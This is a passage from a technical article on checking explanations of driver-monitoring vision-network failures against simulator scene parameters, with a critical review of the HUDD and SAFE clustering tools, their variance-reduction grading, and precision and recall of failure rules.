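# Checking explanations of vision-model failures against simulator scene parameters

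## Failures, explanations and what a simulator records

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer about it, either a class ("head turned left") or a number (such as the pixel coordinate of the corner of an eye). Such networks make mistakes, and their builders want to know why so they can train the mistakes away, design around them or at least warn about them. Engineers propose reasons after looking through the failing images, and software tools now do too. These proposals are hard to check with photographs because nobody recorded scene details such as the angle of the lamp. A rendering simulator, which is a graphics program that draws an image from a numerical description of a scene, keeps that description. An engineer can therefore compare a proposed reason with the values behind each image, and can also change one value and render the scene again.

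### A network that sorts head poses

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with IEE, a car-industry supplier that develops cameras to watch drivers for signs such as drowsiness. They trained a network to sort cropped pictures of heads into nine classes: straight, turned left, turned right, the four diagonal poses, reclined, and looking up. All the pictures came from a simulator that IEE had built on MakeHuman, a tool for modelling people, and Blender, an open-source 3D graphics package, and were grey to imitate a car camera. The network follows AlexNet, an image-classification design from 2012, so the case is small and old by present standards. It correctly classified 94.45% of its 16,013 training images and 44.07% of 2,825 test images, misclassifying 1,580 of the test images.

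Part of that drop obviously comes from testing on a new face. The training images show six face models and the test images show a seventh, because a product on the road would have to work for drivers its makers had never photographed. But the new face can't explain why the network failed on 1,580 test images and got the other 1,245 right, since it appears in all of them. The difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the angle of the head, the lamp or the camera.

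A classifier fails when it outputs the wrong class. The cut-offs between the nine classes lie at −10° and 10° on the horizontal and vertical head angles, so classifying a head at 11° as straight counts as a failure, just as it would for a head at 70°. When the output is a number, researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Another network in the same study locates 27 landmarks on the face, such as points around the eyes and mouth, and Fahmy and colleagues count its output as a failure when the landmarks are on average more than four pixels from their true positions. A limit of five pixels would give a different set of failures, and possibly a different explanation for them.

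### Four forms of explanation

A failure explanation is a claim about which input properties make the network fail across a range of inputs, not just on a single image. For example, the network may fail on a head turned 43 degrees, but the engineer wants to learn about heads turned more than 40 degrees (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022, *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*). These explanations take the form of clusters, rules, heatmaps or sentences.

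A root cause cluster is a group of failing images that a tool identifies as possibly sharing one cause. HUDD, the tool introduced in the 2020 study, forms its clusters from similarities in the network's internal workings. The clusters come without descriptions, so an engineer must look at the images and name what they have in common. The engineer may well notice that all the faces turn left but miss that the light also falls from one particular angle.

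A rule states the claim as a condition on scene parameters, the values the simulator uses to render an image. In an example from the 2022 paper, a gaze estimate is wrong when the driver's head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45, which leaves both eyes barely visible and in shadow. A blindspot is a describable subset of images on which a model does markedly worse than on others, and a good rule would specify which images belong to it.

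A heatmap shows how much each pixel or neuron contributed to an output, according to the method that produced the map. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) includes a heatmap for the head-pose network in which the mouth had a large influence on the output.

An explanation can be a sentence that gives the reason for a failure in ordinary words. The same thesis reports a survey with one descriptive sentence for each unsafe value. An unsafe value is a parameter value near which the experimenters expect failures, such as the boundary between two classes. Some newer tools work with named features from the start. *SeFaR* (2026) takes a list of features from the user, picks those that best explain the failures and searches for others missing from the list.

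How much work it takes to check an explanation depends on its form. A rule about head angle and lamp position is already in the simulator's units. For a sentence such as "the head is turned far to the left", someone has to decide how many degrees count as "far". A heatmap is the hardest to check because it marks a place in the image without showing which property of that place matters. If it highlights the mouth, the mouth might matter because it is open, because the lamp lights it, or because its position indicates the angle of the head.

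### Why safety engineers ask for reasons

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives carmakers and their suppliers a formal reason to want explanations. It addresses vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because a function does not perceive its surroundings correctly. BSI, the British standards body, lists the standard, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as current and under review. The standard covers functions that use machine learning, and its seventh clause deals with identifying and evaluating "potential triggering conditions". ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse.

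One of the standard's examples involves a system similar to the head-pose network. A car with a highway driving assistant uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory, and another makes the camera system miss the driver's inattention. Harm follows only if both conditions are present and the driver is not paying attention. In such a car, a head-pose failure would remove one of the safeguards but would not cause a crash by itself.

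In the clause, ISO calls a condition "potential" when nobody has yet established that it can initiate the reaction. A cluster or rule that the tool has just produced is a potential condition in this sense.

Engineers must also judge how often a condition will arise on the road. Fahmy and colleagues, who worked from the 2019 predecessor of the standard, give the example of a shadow that partly covers a driver's face while the head is turned. Engineers can estimate how likely that is from what they know about drivers and daylight, but they can't do this for a folder of similar images or a bright patch on a heatmap until somebody has identified what it represents. Average accuracy can't replace this judgment, because it can be high even when the model fails on a dangerous pose, if the test set contains very few images of that pose.

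### From scene parameters to an image

The scene parameters form a vector, θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). The renderer R places the face model in the scene, turns the head, sets up the camera and the lamp, and computes the light that arrives at each pixel. The result is an image, R(θ). A second function, L, reads the correct answer off the same vector without anyone looking at the picture. In one eye simulator, for example, Fahmy and colleagues assign the label "top centre" whenever the gaze angle lies between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees. For a classifier f, a failure is then a θ for which

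f(R(θ)) ≠ L(θ),

and for a network with numerical output it is a θ for which the distance between f(R(θ)) and L(θ) exceeds the stated limit.

Analysts often have to compute the quantity that interests them from the simulator's records, because it is not an entry of θ. Such a quantity is a derived parameter. For example, the 2020 study uses the coordinates that the simulator saves to compute the distance between the bottom of the pupil and the lower eyelid, which shows whether the eye sits unusually low.

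The idea of treating a graphics engine as a function of its parameters and using it to test vision systems predates these tools. Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues proposed it as a validation framework in *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (2015). Their platform samples a scene's parameter values from a probability model of the domain (streets, vehicles, weather) and builds a virtual world from them. It runs on Blender, and scripts can access all the parameters of its shaders, the small programs that compute how surfaces and air affect light.

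They tried it on an assumption from video surveillance, that a change in lighting mostly preserves the order of brightness among the pixels of a small patch. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order survives and 0 if it does not. The average for rendered and real scenes respectively was 0.67 and 0.65 in daylight, 0.46 and 0.54 in fog, and 0.24 and 0.26 at night, so the three conditions ranked in the same order in both. But at shadow boundaries under changing global light, the rendered patches scored 0.09 and the real ones 0.60, an early example of what people now call the sim-to-real gap.

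Researchers have since applied the approach to much larger models. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) use controlled 3D scenes to measure how strongly 20 convolutional and transformer-based models depend on each scene factor. *LychSim* (2026) includes a search through a simulator's parameter space for weaknesses in vision models. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applies the method to car interiors again, this time with models that describe the scene in words, and compares the failures with reconstructed real scenes.

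### What face and eye simulators record

An explanation can be checked only if the simulator records a parameter that corresponds to it, and the lists of recorded parameters are shorter than one might expect. The eye simulator in the 2020 study is UnityEyes, which Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues released in 2016 with *Learning an appearance-based gaze estimator from one million synthesised images*. They derived its eye-region model from 20 high-resolution head scans and rendered it in the Unity game engine (the 2020 study gives Blender, apparently by mistake). The other simulators in the table are IEE's own.

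| Simulator | Described by | Values on record | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnityEyes | Wood and colleagues | Gaze direction, head pose, pupil and iris size, iris texture, lighting, eye-region shape coefficients, landmarks | Hair, make-up |
| IEE simulator, 2020 | Fahmy and colleagues | Camera location and direction; lamp location, direction and colour; head pose; landmarks | Expression, shape and position of facial features |
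| IEE-Faces, 2022 | Fahmy and colleagues | 13 parameters: camera location and direction, lamp location, three head angles, choice of face model | Expression, lamp colour |
| IEE-Humans, 2022 | Fahmy and colleagues | 23 parameters: lamp location, direction and colour; camera height; three head angles; age; gender; settings for eyes and skin | Expression, landmarks |

A simulator may record values that the user cannot set. In UnityEyes, the user chooses ranges for the gaze and camera angles, and the program then picks the face shape, skin texture and lighting at random. A University of Cambridge tutorial page shows the file that the program saves with each image, which includes these random choices and their shape coefficients.

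In the 2020 study, some failures of an eye-state network involved thin, almond-shaped eyes. Fahmy and colleagues describe this shape as an aspect of the simulation that parameters do not control, which is correct. An analyst could still have compared the saved shape coefficients of failing and passing eyes, although coefficients from a statistical shape model are not labelled with names like "almond".

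The gap between explanations and what the simulator records is wider for the head-pose network. White teeth were visible in some of the images it failed on. They are a plausible explanation, because no training image showed teeth and they stand out in a grey picture. But the IEE simulator has no parameter for expression or an open mouth, so its records contain nothing to check this explanation against.

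Other face renderers have controls for expression. The generator in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) has 100 components for expression, 199 for shape, 199 for colour and 27 for illumination. A version in *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (2018) also has six pose parameters. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (2021) uses FLAME, a face model learned from 3,800 head scans, which has a movable jaw, neck and eyeballs as well as expression controls. If the jaw angle had been recorded, one could at least have checked whether the failures tended to occur with an open mouth.

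Rendering speed also sets a practical limit. UnityEyes renders and saves an image in 23 milliseconds. On the hardware of the 2022 study, IEE-Faces took 20 seconds per image and the more detailed IEE-Humans took 100. At those speeds, a thousand new images would take about five and a half hours with IEE-Faces and 28 hours with IEE-Humans.

### Three claims under the name of ground truth

Suppose a tool proposes that the head-pose network fails when the lamp stands far to the left. Saying that the simulator supplies the ground truth could mean that it records the lamp's position in every image, that the lamp is further left in the failing images than in the passing ones, or that the lamp's position makes the network fail. The simulator by itself provides only the recorded positions.

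The simulator's record is still useful. ISO observes that a complete description of a scene can exist only in simulation, since a car on a real road has only its sensor data, which may be incomplete or wrong. The simulator gives the lamp's exact coordinates, but not whether a shadow fell across the eyes, which the analyst must derive or look for.

To show a difference between failing and passing images, one has to run the network, sort the images by outcome and compare the parameter values. A common measure for clusters is variance reduction, which is one minus the ratio of a parameter's variance inside the cluster to its variance in a reference set of images. If the lamp angle has a variance of 20 in the cluster and 100 in the reference set, the reduction is 0.8. This value depends on the reference set. Any difference between failing and passing images also depends on how the scenes were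 sampled. For example, if the lamp was on the left mostly when the head was turned, and turned heads cause the failures, the lamp will be on the left more often in the failing images even if its position has no effect on the network.

The 2022 paper gives an example of a real regularity that is not a cause. A search program that looks for failing images may converge on people with blue eyes whose heads are turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the network. The record would show blue eyes in every image. The 2020 study defines a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or removes the defect. Under that definition, reading the record is not enough to establish a root cause, because someone has to remove the suspected source and check whether the defect is reduced.

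With a simulator, experimenters can test an explanation by intervention, which means rendering the scene again with a chosen parameter changed and the others held fixed. For example, they can change the eyes from blue to brown, keep the head at 45 degrees, and check whether the network still fails. They can also use a planted failure, whose cause they introduced on purpose, to see whether a tool finds that cause.

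For the head-pose network, the head angle affects the image and determines its correct label. Turning the head from 5° to 15° changes the correct class, so the new image needs to be scored against its new label. Moving the lamp changes the image but not the correct class.

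## Comparing clusters of failures with scene parameters

HUDD and SAFE, two tools from the University of Luxembourg group that worked with IEE, sort failing images into root cause clusters. Neither tool uses scene parameters to form its clusters, so both can also run on photographs, which have none. The researchers use the parameters afterwards to grade the clusters. They reason that if the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, they should have similar values on at least one parameter, and those values should lie where one would expect the network to have trouble.

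### How HUDD forms its clusters

HUDD stands for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). It compares failing images by which neurons mattered to the wrong output. To find this out, Fahmy and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network. The network processes the image as usual while the program stores the activity of every neuron. The program then takes the score of the chosen class and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer. In a simple fully connected layer, the relevance of neuron i is

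Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢ w⁺ᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ w⁺ⱼₖ ] · Rₖ

where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, w⁺ᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above (counting only positive weights), and Rₖ is the relevance that neuron k has already received. If neuron k has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2.

A layer's relevance values form its heatmap. For the eighth layer of the AlexNet design, each image's heatmap is a table of 169 by 256 numbers. HUDD rescales the values in each layer to between 0 and 1 and computes the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images. The 1,580 failures of the head-pose network give about 1.25 million pairs per layer.

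HUDD then groups the images with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, a standard algorithm. Each image starts as its own cluster, and at every step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD plots the average distance within clusters, weighted by cluster size, against the number of clusters and finds the bend after which more clusters reduce that distance little. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. For the network that locates facial landmarks, the procedure traces back only the landmark with the largest error and runs once for each of seven parts of the face.

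The engineer receives the clusters as folders of images. For the gaze network, Fahmy and colleagues found some clusters in which the pupil was barely visible and others in which the gaze angle was close to the border between two classes. In another cluster, the eyes looked straight ahead. The network has eight classes arranged in a ring, from top left round to middle left, and none for the centre, so no class was correct for these images. This cluster is a good example of the method's value because it led the researchers to a gap in the class definitions, which more training images would not fill.

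### How SAFE forms its clusters

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, as well as code that computes relevance for each type of layer. Companies often buy networks they can't modify. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for building SAFE, which needs only the failing images.

SAFE passes each image through VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It discards VGG16's classification and keeps 512 numbers from a late layer (4,096 in the later tool paper) as a description of the image. It then compresses this description to 256 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

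SAFE clusters images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. DBSCAN has two settings, a distance ε and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with at least that many neighbours within ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, and other images within ε of a core point join its cluster. The remaining images are noise and belong to no cluster. SAFE sets ε from the distances between nearest neighbours and chooses the minimum number using a score for how compact and well separated the clusters are. In a worked example on the head-pose network, it chose ε = 0.9 and a minimum of nine, which gave 20 clusters. Attaoui and colleagues credit much of SAFE's performance to DBSCAN's ability to form clusters of any shape.

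SAFE also produces clusters much faster than HUDD. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) report times of 2.5 to 3.5 minutes for SAFE and 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD.

SAFE groups failing images by the similarity of their VGG16 features. The failing network affects this grouping only by determining which images are failures. HUDD is more closely linked to the failing network because its heatmaps are computed from that network's neurons, though the heatmaps' value as explanations is disputed.

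### Variance reduction, worked through

Both studies grade a cluster C by its variance reduction on a parameter p, with all the failing images as the reference set:

reduction = 1 − (variance of p in C) / (variance of p in all failing images).

Suppose a cluster contains five images in which the head is turned by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees. The mean is 10, the squared deviations add up to 10, and dividing by four gives a variance of 2.5. If the variance of this angle over all failing images is 400, the reduction in variance is 1 − 2.5/400, or 0.994. Suppose the lamp's positions along one axis in the same images are −30, −20, 10, 40 and 50. Their variance is 1,250. If the variance over all failing images is 1,000, the reduction is −0.25, so the lamp positions are more spread out in the cluster than over all failures. An engineer would therefore look at the head angle and ignore the lamp position.

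Plain averages and variances can mislead when the parameter is an angle. UnityEyes records a head tilted fully one way as 20° and fully the other way as 340°, so two nearly level heads may have values of 1° and 359°. The average of these values is 180° and their variance is very large, although the heads point almost the same way.

A cluster passes the main test if the variance of at least one parameter falls by 50% or more. This threshold is fairly lenient, because halving the variance shrinks the standard deviation only to 71% of its former size. If head angles had a standard deviation of 40°, it would fall to 28°, and few people would notice that difference in a folder of images. A 90% reduction in variance would shrink the standard deviation to 32% of its former size, or about 13° in this example, which is much easier to see.

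Because the formula compares a cluster with the other failures, it doesn't reveal a cause that nearly all failures share. If almost every failure of the drowsiness network had an eye opening close to 20 pixels, the border between "open" and "closed", then the eye opening would vary about as little across all failures as within any one cluster, and the reduction in variance would be close to zero. Comparing the cluster with the whole test set would reveal the cause. The shorter tool papers, including *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), describe the reference set as the whole test set, but the formula in both full studies divides by the variance of the failing images.

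### HUDD's results

Fahmy and colleagues evaluated four networks that work on rendered images. For the gaze and drowsiness networks, they used 13 parameters, some recorded by UnityEyes and others derived, such as the distance between the eyelids. For the head-pose network, they used the head angles, the position and direction of the camera and lamp, and the lamp's colour. For the landmark network, they used the horizontal and vertical coordinates of all 27 points, or 54 values.

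To judge whether the shared value could plausibly explain the failure, they listed unsafe values in advance, using their knowledge of the domain. These include the borders between classes, the extreme head angles at which part of the face disappears, an eye opening of 64 pixels (abnormally wide), and a pupil that is mostly under an eyelid. A cluster counts as explanatory if a parameter on this list has a reduction of at least 50% and the cluster's average for that parameter is close to an unsafe value. "Close" means within 25% of the distance between the unsafe values on either side of the average. For a few parameters, such as the distance between pupil and eyelid, the average only has to be at or below the unsafe value.

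| Network | Clusters | Images per cluster (calculated) | Some parameter reduced by 50% | Some parameter reduced by 90% | Also near an unsafe value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 16 | 336 | 100% | 93% | 13 of 15 |
| Drowsiness | 14 | 36 | 57% | 29% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 17 | 93 | 100% | 82% | 15 of 17 |
| Landmarks | 71 | 22 | 96% | 85% | not graded |

The figures for 90% come from Attaoui and colleagues' later comparison. For landmarks, the average stated in the original study implies about 74%, not 85%. The original study also reports 16 clusters for the gaze network in one place and 15 in another. It leaves the landmark network out of the last column because a misplaced landmark can depend on face shape, pose and camera together, and the researchers could not say beforehand which values should be unsafe.

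The results were weakest for the drowsiness network, where six of the 14 clusters had no parameter whose variance fell by half. The other eight did, and all eight also passed the unsafe-value test.

### SAFE compared with HUDD

Attaoui and colleagues ran SAFE on the same tasks. Because a network's failures depend on its training, they trained the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks ten times each, using a different split of the images each time, and applied SAFE to every version. IEE supplied the landmark network already trained, so they ran SAFE on it only once. There is also only one HUDD result per network, because HUDD's distance calculations took too long to repeat.

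| | Clusters, SAFE (median) | Clusters, HUDD | Explanatory, SAFE (median) | Explanatory, HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE (median) | Unsafe values covered, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 25 | 16 | 86% | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Drowsiness | 26 | 14 | 100% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| Head pose | 24 | 17 | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% |

SAFE's clear advantage in variance reduction was again on the drowsiness network. In the median run, all of SAFE's clusters had a parameter whose variance was reduced by 90%, compared with 29% of HUDD's clusters. The two tools were close for head pose, where HUDD was ahead at the 80% threshold, with 100% of its clusters meeting it compared with a median of 92% for SAFE.

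Attaoui and colleagues tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the median of SAFE's ten results differs from HUDD's single result. For the share of explanatory clusters, the p-values were 0.99 for gaze, 0.002 for drowsiness and 0.02 for head pose. The test treats HUDD's result as exact, but that result would presumably also change if the network were trained again, so the gap of two percentage points for head pose could easily close. The 43-point gap for drowsiness is less likely to close, since even SAFE's worst run reached 93%.

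Another difference between the tools is that HUDD puts every failing image in a cluster, whereas SAFE drops the ones that DBSCAN labels as noise. Dropping these images makes the remaining clusters tighter, and the variance measure does not penalize this.

Coverage is the share of unsafe values that at least one cluster matches. Attaoui and colleagues argue that the ideal is 100%, because the simulators draw parameter values uniformly, so every unsafe value is equally likely to occur in the test images. But a value can occur often without making the network fail, and a good tool should leave such a value uncovered. For example, in the run they describe in detail for the drowsiness network, SAFE matched 10 of 14 unsafe values and HUDD matched 7. Two of SAFE's three extra values were gaze angles on the border between gaze classes. This network decides only whether the eye is open, so it isn't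 obvious why such an angle would make it fail. Both tools covered all the unsafe values for the two parameters that Attaoui and colleagues consider relevant to this network, the eye opening and the distance between pupil and eyelid.

SAFE's larger number of clusters helps it here too, as every additional cluster is another opportunity to land near an unsafe value.

In the same study, nineteen doctoral students at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa each looked at three sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, drawn at random from clusters for different networks. For each set, they ticked what the images had in common on a list that included sentences such as "The eyes are abnormally open" and the option "None of the above". An answer was correct if it matched the unsafe value that the researchers had assigned to the cluster.

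With five images, 17 of 19 people (89%) answered correctly, compared with 16 of 19 (84%) with ten images and 14 of 19 (74%) with fifteen. Fisher's exact test found no significant difference between five images and ten (p = 1) or between five and fifteen (p = 0.4). Attaoui and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more tiring to study and more likely to contain images that lack the common feature. They conclude that five images per cluster are enough, which limits the work of using the tools. An engineer using HUDD, for example, would look at 5.4% of the head-pose failures.

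The result supports only the claim that people can see in a handful of images the property that the parameters also indicate, at least when they can choose it from a list, which an engineer would not have. The students were also not asked whether the property made the network fail, and they could have identified it just as well in images that the network had classified correctly.

### How often a random cluster would pass

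Neither study reports how many clusters would pass if they were random samples of failing images. Readers can estimate this number from the published cluster sizes and parameter counts, and the estimate differs greatly between networks.

The landmark network has the smallest clusters and the most parameters. Take 22 failing images at random and assume that each parameter follows a normal distribution. Then 21 times the ratio of the sample variance to the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 21 degrees of freedom. The variance falls by at least half when this quantity is 10.5 or less, which happens with a probability of about 2.83%. That is small for one parameter, but a cluster needs only one success in 54 tries. If the parameters were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

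1 − (1 − 0.0283)⁵⁴ ≈ 0.79.

About 79% of random clusters would therefore pass the 50% test, which makes HUDD's 96% much less impressive. But the 79% is too high because it assumes that the 54 coordinates are independent, when all 27 landmarks move together as a head turns. If the coordinates behaved like ten independent quantities, only about 25% of random clusters would pass. The true rate is probably between these figures, and the simplest way to find it would be to draw random clusters of the same sizes from the actual failures and count how many pass.

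The problem disappears at the 90% threshold, where only about three random clusters in a million would pass, even with 54 independent parameters. At least 74% of HUDD's landmark clusters passed, so those clusters do contain similar faces.

For the other networks chance matters less. HUDD's drowsiness clusters have 36 images on average, and with 13 independent parameters about 7% of random clusters would pass at 50%, or one in 14. Eight did. The head-pose and gaze clusters are so large that random ones would almost never pass. SAFE's drowsiness clusters are smaller, with 15 images on average, and there the chance at 50% rises to about 58%. But all of them also passed at 90% in the median run, where a random cluster of that size would succeed about once in 9,000 tries. (Cluster sizes vary around these averages, and small clusters pass more easily than large ones.)

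The unsafe-value test has a more serious problem. An average between two unsafe values counts as close if it lies in the first or last quarter of the interval, so an average that fell at random would pass half the time. For the gaze classes, which are 45° wide, "close to a border" means within 11.25° of one.

The rule becomes very lenient where the unsafe values are far apart. One of the two head angles has unsafe values at 10° and 74.17°. Because these are about 64° apart, a cluster with an average of 26° counts as close to the border at 10°, although a head at 26° is well inside the neighbouring class. The list for head pose also includes 0°, the middle of the "straight" class, where one would expect the fewest confusions between straight and turned heads.

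A cluster can also pass the test on more than one parameter. If only one head angle were tight in each cluster, chance would give eight or nine passes out of 17, and 15 would be very unlikely. If both angles were tight in every cluster, three quarters would pass by chance, and 15 or more out of 17 would happen about one time in six. The published figures don't show which case applied. The score of 15 out of 17 is therefore weak evidence that the head-pose clusters are near the class borders, and a fixed tolerance of two or three degrees would have made a better test.

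### Why similar pictures share parameters

The parameter shared by a cluster of failures may have nothing to do with the failures, even when the cluster is far tighter than expected by chance, as most of the clusters seem to be.

The renderer computes the image from the parameters, and some parameters, such as the head angle and the camera position, change a large part of the picture. Two images that look alike will usually have similar values for these. Any method that groups images by appearance must therefore produce clusters with a low variance in the head angle, regardless of what the images are or how the network handled them. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand treat similar parameter values as a sign that the images in a cluster look alike, so that an engineer can spot what they share. Variance reduction works well as a check on this similarity. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand also assume that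 a cluster explains the failure if the shared value is close to one that is likely to cause failures. But that likelihood comes from the researchers' own list of unsafe values, and the grading does not measure it.

Neither evaluation applies the same clustering to correctly classified images, a control that would show how much the scores depend on appearance alone. The head-pose network classified 1,245 test images correctly. Grouping those into clusters of about the same size would presumably also produce one group of heads turned left and another of heads looking up. If these clusters passed the two tests as often as the clusters of failures, the tests would provide no information about why the network fails. If the clusters of failures were close to unsafe values much more often, those values would at least be associated with failure. HUDD can be included in this comparison too, because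 relevance propagation produces heatmaps for both correct and wrong outputs.

A simpler check compares failure rates and needs no clustering. The head-pose network fails on 56% of its test images overall. For a cluster of heads turned by about 10°, one can take every test image with a similar angle, whether the network's prediction was right or wrong, and compute the share of failures. If it is 90%, the angle is worth investigating. If it is 56%, the cluster represents a common kind of image on which the network does no worse than usual.

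Some related work does use this kind of control. *TopoMap* (2025) clusters test inputs by their features and tests whether the clusters expose faults that the experimenters introduced by altering how a network is trained. It compares each selection of clusters with a random selection of the same number of inputs, and counts the clusters as exposing a fault only if the random inputs are substantially less likely to reveal it.

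Other studies conventionally treat each cluster of failures as having its own cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) follows HUDD and SAFE in clustering wrong predictions, and uses the number of clusters to estimate how many distinct faults a set of tests has found. It describes this as an approximation that assumes different clusters have different causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, also count each cluster as one fault when comparing 15 ways to choose test inputs. They acknowledge that the count is only as good as the clustering, and they examine how well clusters correspond to faults before choosing a clustering method. *CAFD* (2026) uses the same kind of count and cites earlier observations that inputs in one cluster fail for the same reason. If clusters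 mostly reflect appearance, these counts are a useful measure of how varied the failing images look, but not of how many distinct faults the tests have found.

Retraining gives some independent evidence, since removing a root cause should reduce the failures. Fahmy and colleagues retrained the head-pose network with added images that resembled the clusters, and its accuracy rose from 44.07% to 68.13%. Two baselines with the same labelling budget, which chose their images without using the clusters, reached 66.73% and 66.30%. SAFE later reached 69.58%. Most of the gain evidently came from two additional face models in the new images, since the baselines benefited from them too. HUDD's clusters added about 1.4 percentage points over the better baseline. That is consistent with the clusters containing some information about causes, but it doesn't show that the cause inferred from any one cluster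 was right. Testing that requires knowing the causes in advance, as the same group did when it compared 99 clustering methods in Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*.

### Teeth and almond-shaped eyes

Ten of the clusters that Fahmy and colleagues graded did not meet the study's conditions for an explanation: two for gaze, six for drowsiness and two for head pose. The researchers looked at the images in these clusters to see what they had in common.

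Both head-pose clusters showed white teeth, for which the simulator has no parameter. Both had also passed the 50% variance test, as all 17 clusters did, so some recorded parameter varied little within each. The researchers nevertheless judged that the teeth were the important feature. They may be right, but the teeth and the recorded parameter may also be connected. All the test images show one face model, and if its lips are slightly parted, the angle of the head or the lamp may determine whether the teeth are visible. The head angle could then be causing the failures, while the teeth merely appear at the same angles. A first check would be to count how many correctly classified images show teeth, which someone would have to do by eye or with another program.

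In the six drowsiness clusters, by contrast, none of the 13 parameters was tight. Some clusters contained thin, almond-shaped eyes, and others had pupils partly hidden by the eyelid. Eye shape was not one of the 13 parameters, and it may matter only indirectly. The correct label depends on whether the eyelids are more than 20 pixels apart, so a naturally narrow eye can be open and still be close to that threshold. The cause would then be an eye opening near 20 pixels, which almond-shaped eyes are one of several ways to produce. Variance reduction might miss this cause, for the reason given earlier, if most of the other failures also have openings near 20 pixels.

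For gaze, one cluster narrowly missed the 50% threshold, with a 44% reduction in the distance between the centres of the pupil and the iris. The researchers reasonably call this threshold arbitrary, and they report that the eyes in this cluster were abnormally open. In the other cluster, the eyelid partly covered the pupils, and the researchers could not define a measure for this from the simulator's records.

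Fahmy and colleagues conclude that in all cases the clusters are clearly associated with plausible causes of failure. They count the ten clusters as successes because they looked at the images and found a shared feature. But a person who looks through a folder of similar images will nearly always find something they share, so almost no cluster could have counted against the tool. Attaoui and colleagues have the same problem when they consider whether their list of unsafe values might be incomplete. They argue that a missing parameter would have produced clusters without a clear root cause, and that they observed no such clusters. But the teeth were easy to see and had no parameter, so a missing parameter can still produce a cluster that seems to have a clear cause.

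## Testing rules by rendering new images

Unlike a folder of similar images, a rule makes a prediction about scenes that nobody has rendered yet, so new renders can show that it is wrong. Suppose the rule is that the head-pose network fails when the head is turned more than 50 degrees and the lamp is on the left. To test this, an engineer samples parameter values at random within the rule's ranges, renders a few hundred scenes, runs the network on them and counts the failures. The engineer then does the same with scenes sampled from the whole parameter space. The rule is useful only if the network fails much more often on the scenes inside it than on the random ones.

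### Precision and recall of a failure rule

Precision is the share of scenes matching the rule on which the network fails. Recall is the share of all failures that match the rule. In symbols,

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of failures that match the rule, FP the number of matching scenes that the network gets right, and FN the number of failures that don't match.

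Suppose the network fails on 200 of 1,000 random scenes. The rule matches 100 of the 1,000, and 80 of those are failures. Its precision is 80% (80/100), four times the overall failure rate of 20%. Its recall is 40% (80/200), so the rule does not explain the other 120 failures.

Rendering new scenes inside the rule measures only its precision. Recall also depends on how often matching scenes come up:

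recall = precision × (share of random scenes that match) / (overall failure rate).

In the example this gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, as before. A very narrow rule can therefore have very high precision but explain almost none of the failures.

Several narrow rules together can make up for this. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), whose rules describe a network's neurons instead of scenes, gives an example with 4,000 images that have a certain feature. One rule matches 2,900 of them and 31 images without the feature, so its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%. Another rule matches the remaining 1,100 and 221 images without the feature, so its precision is 83.27% and its recall is 27.5%. No image can match both rules, so the pair has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 94%.

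High recall with low precision is also common. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), classifiers used time to collision, relative distance and relative speed to predict which encounters with other road users in a simulator would end in failure. Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86 in all scenarios but one, where it was 0.31. Precision was between 0.12 and 0.41, so most of the encounters they flagged did not end in failure.

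### Rules over scene programs

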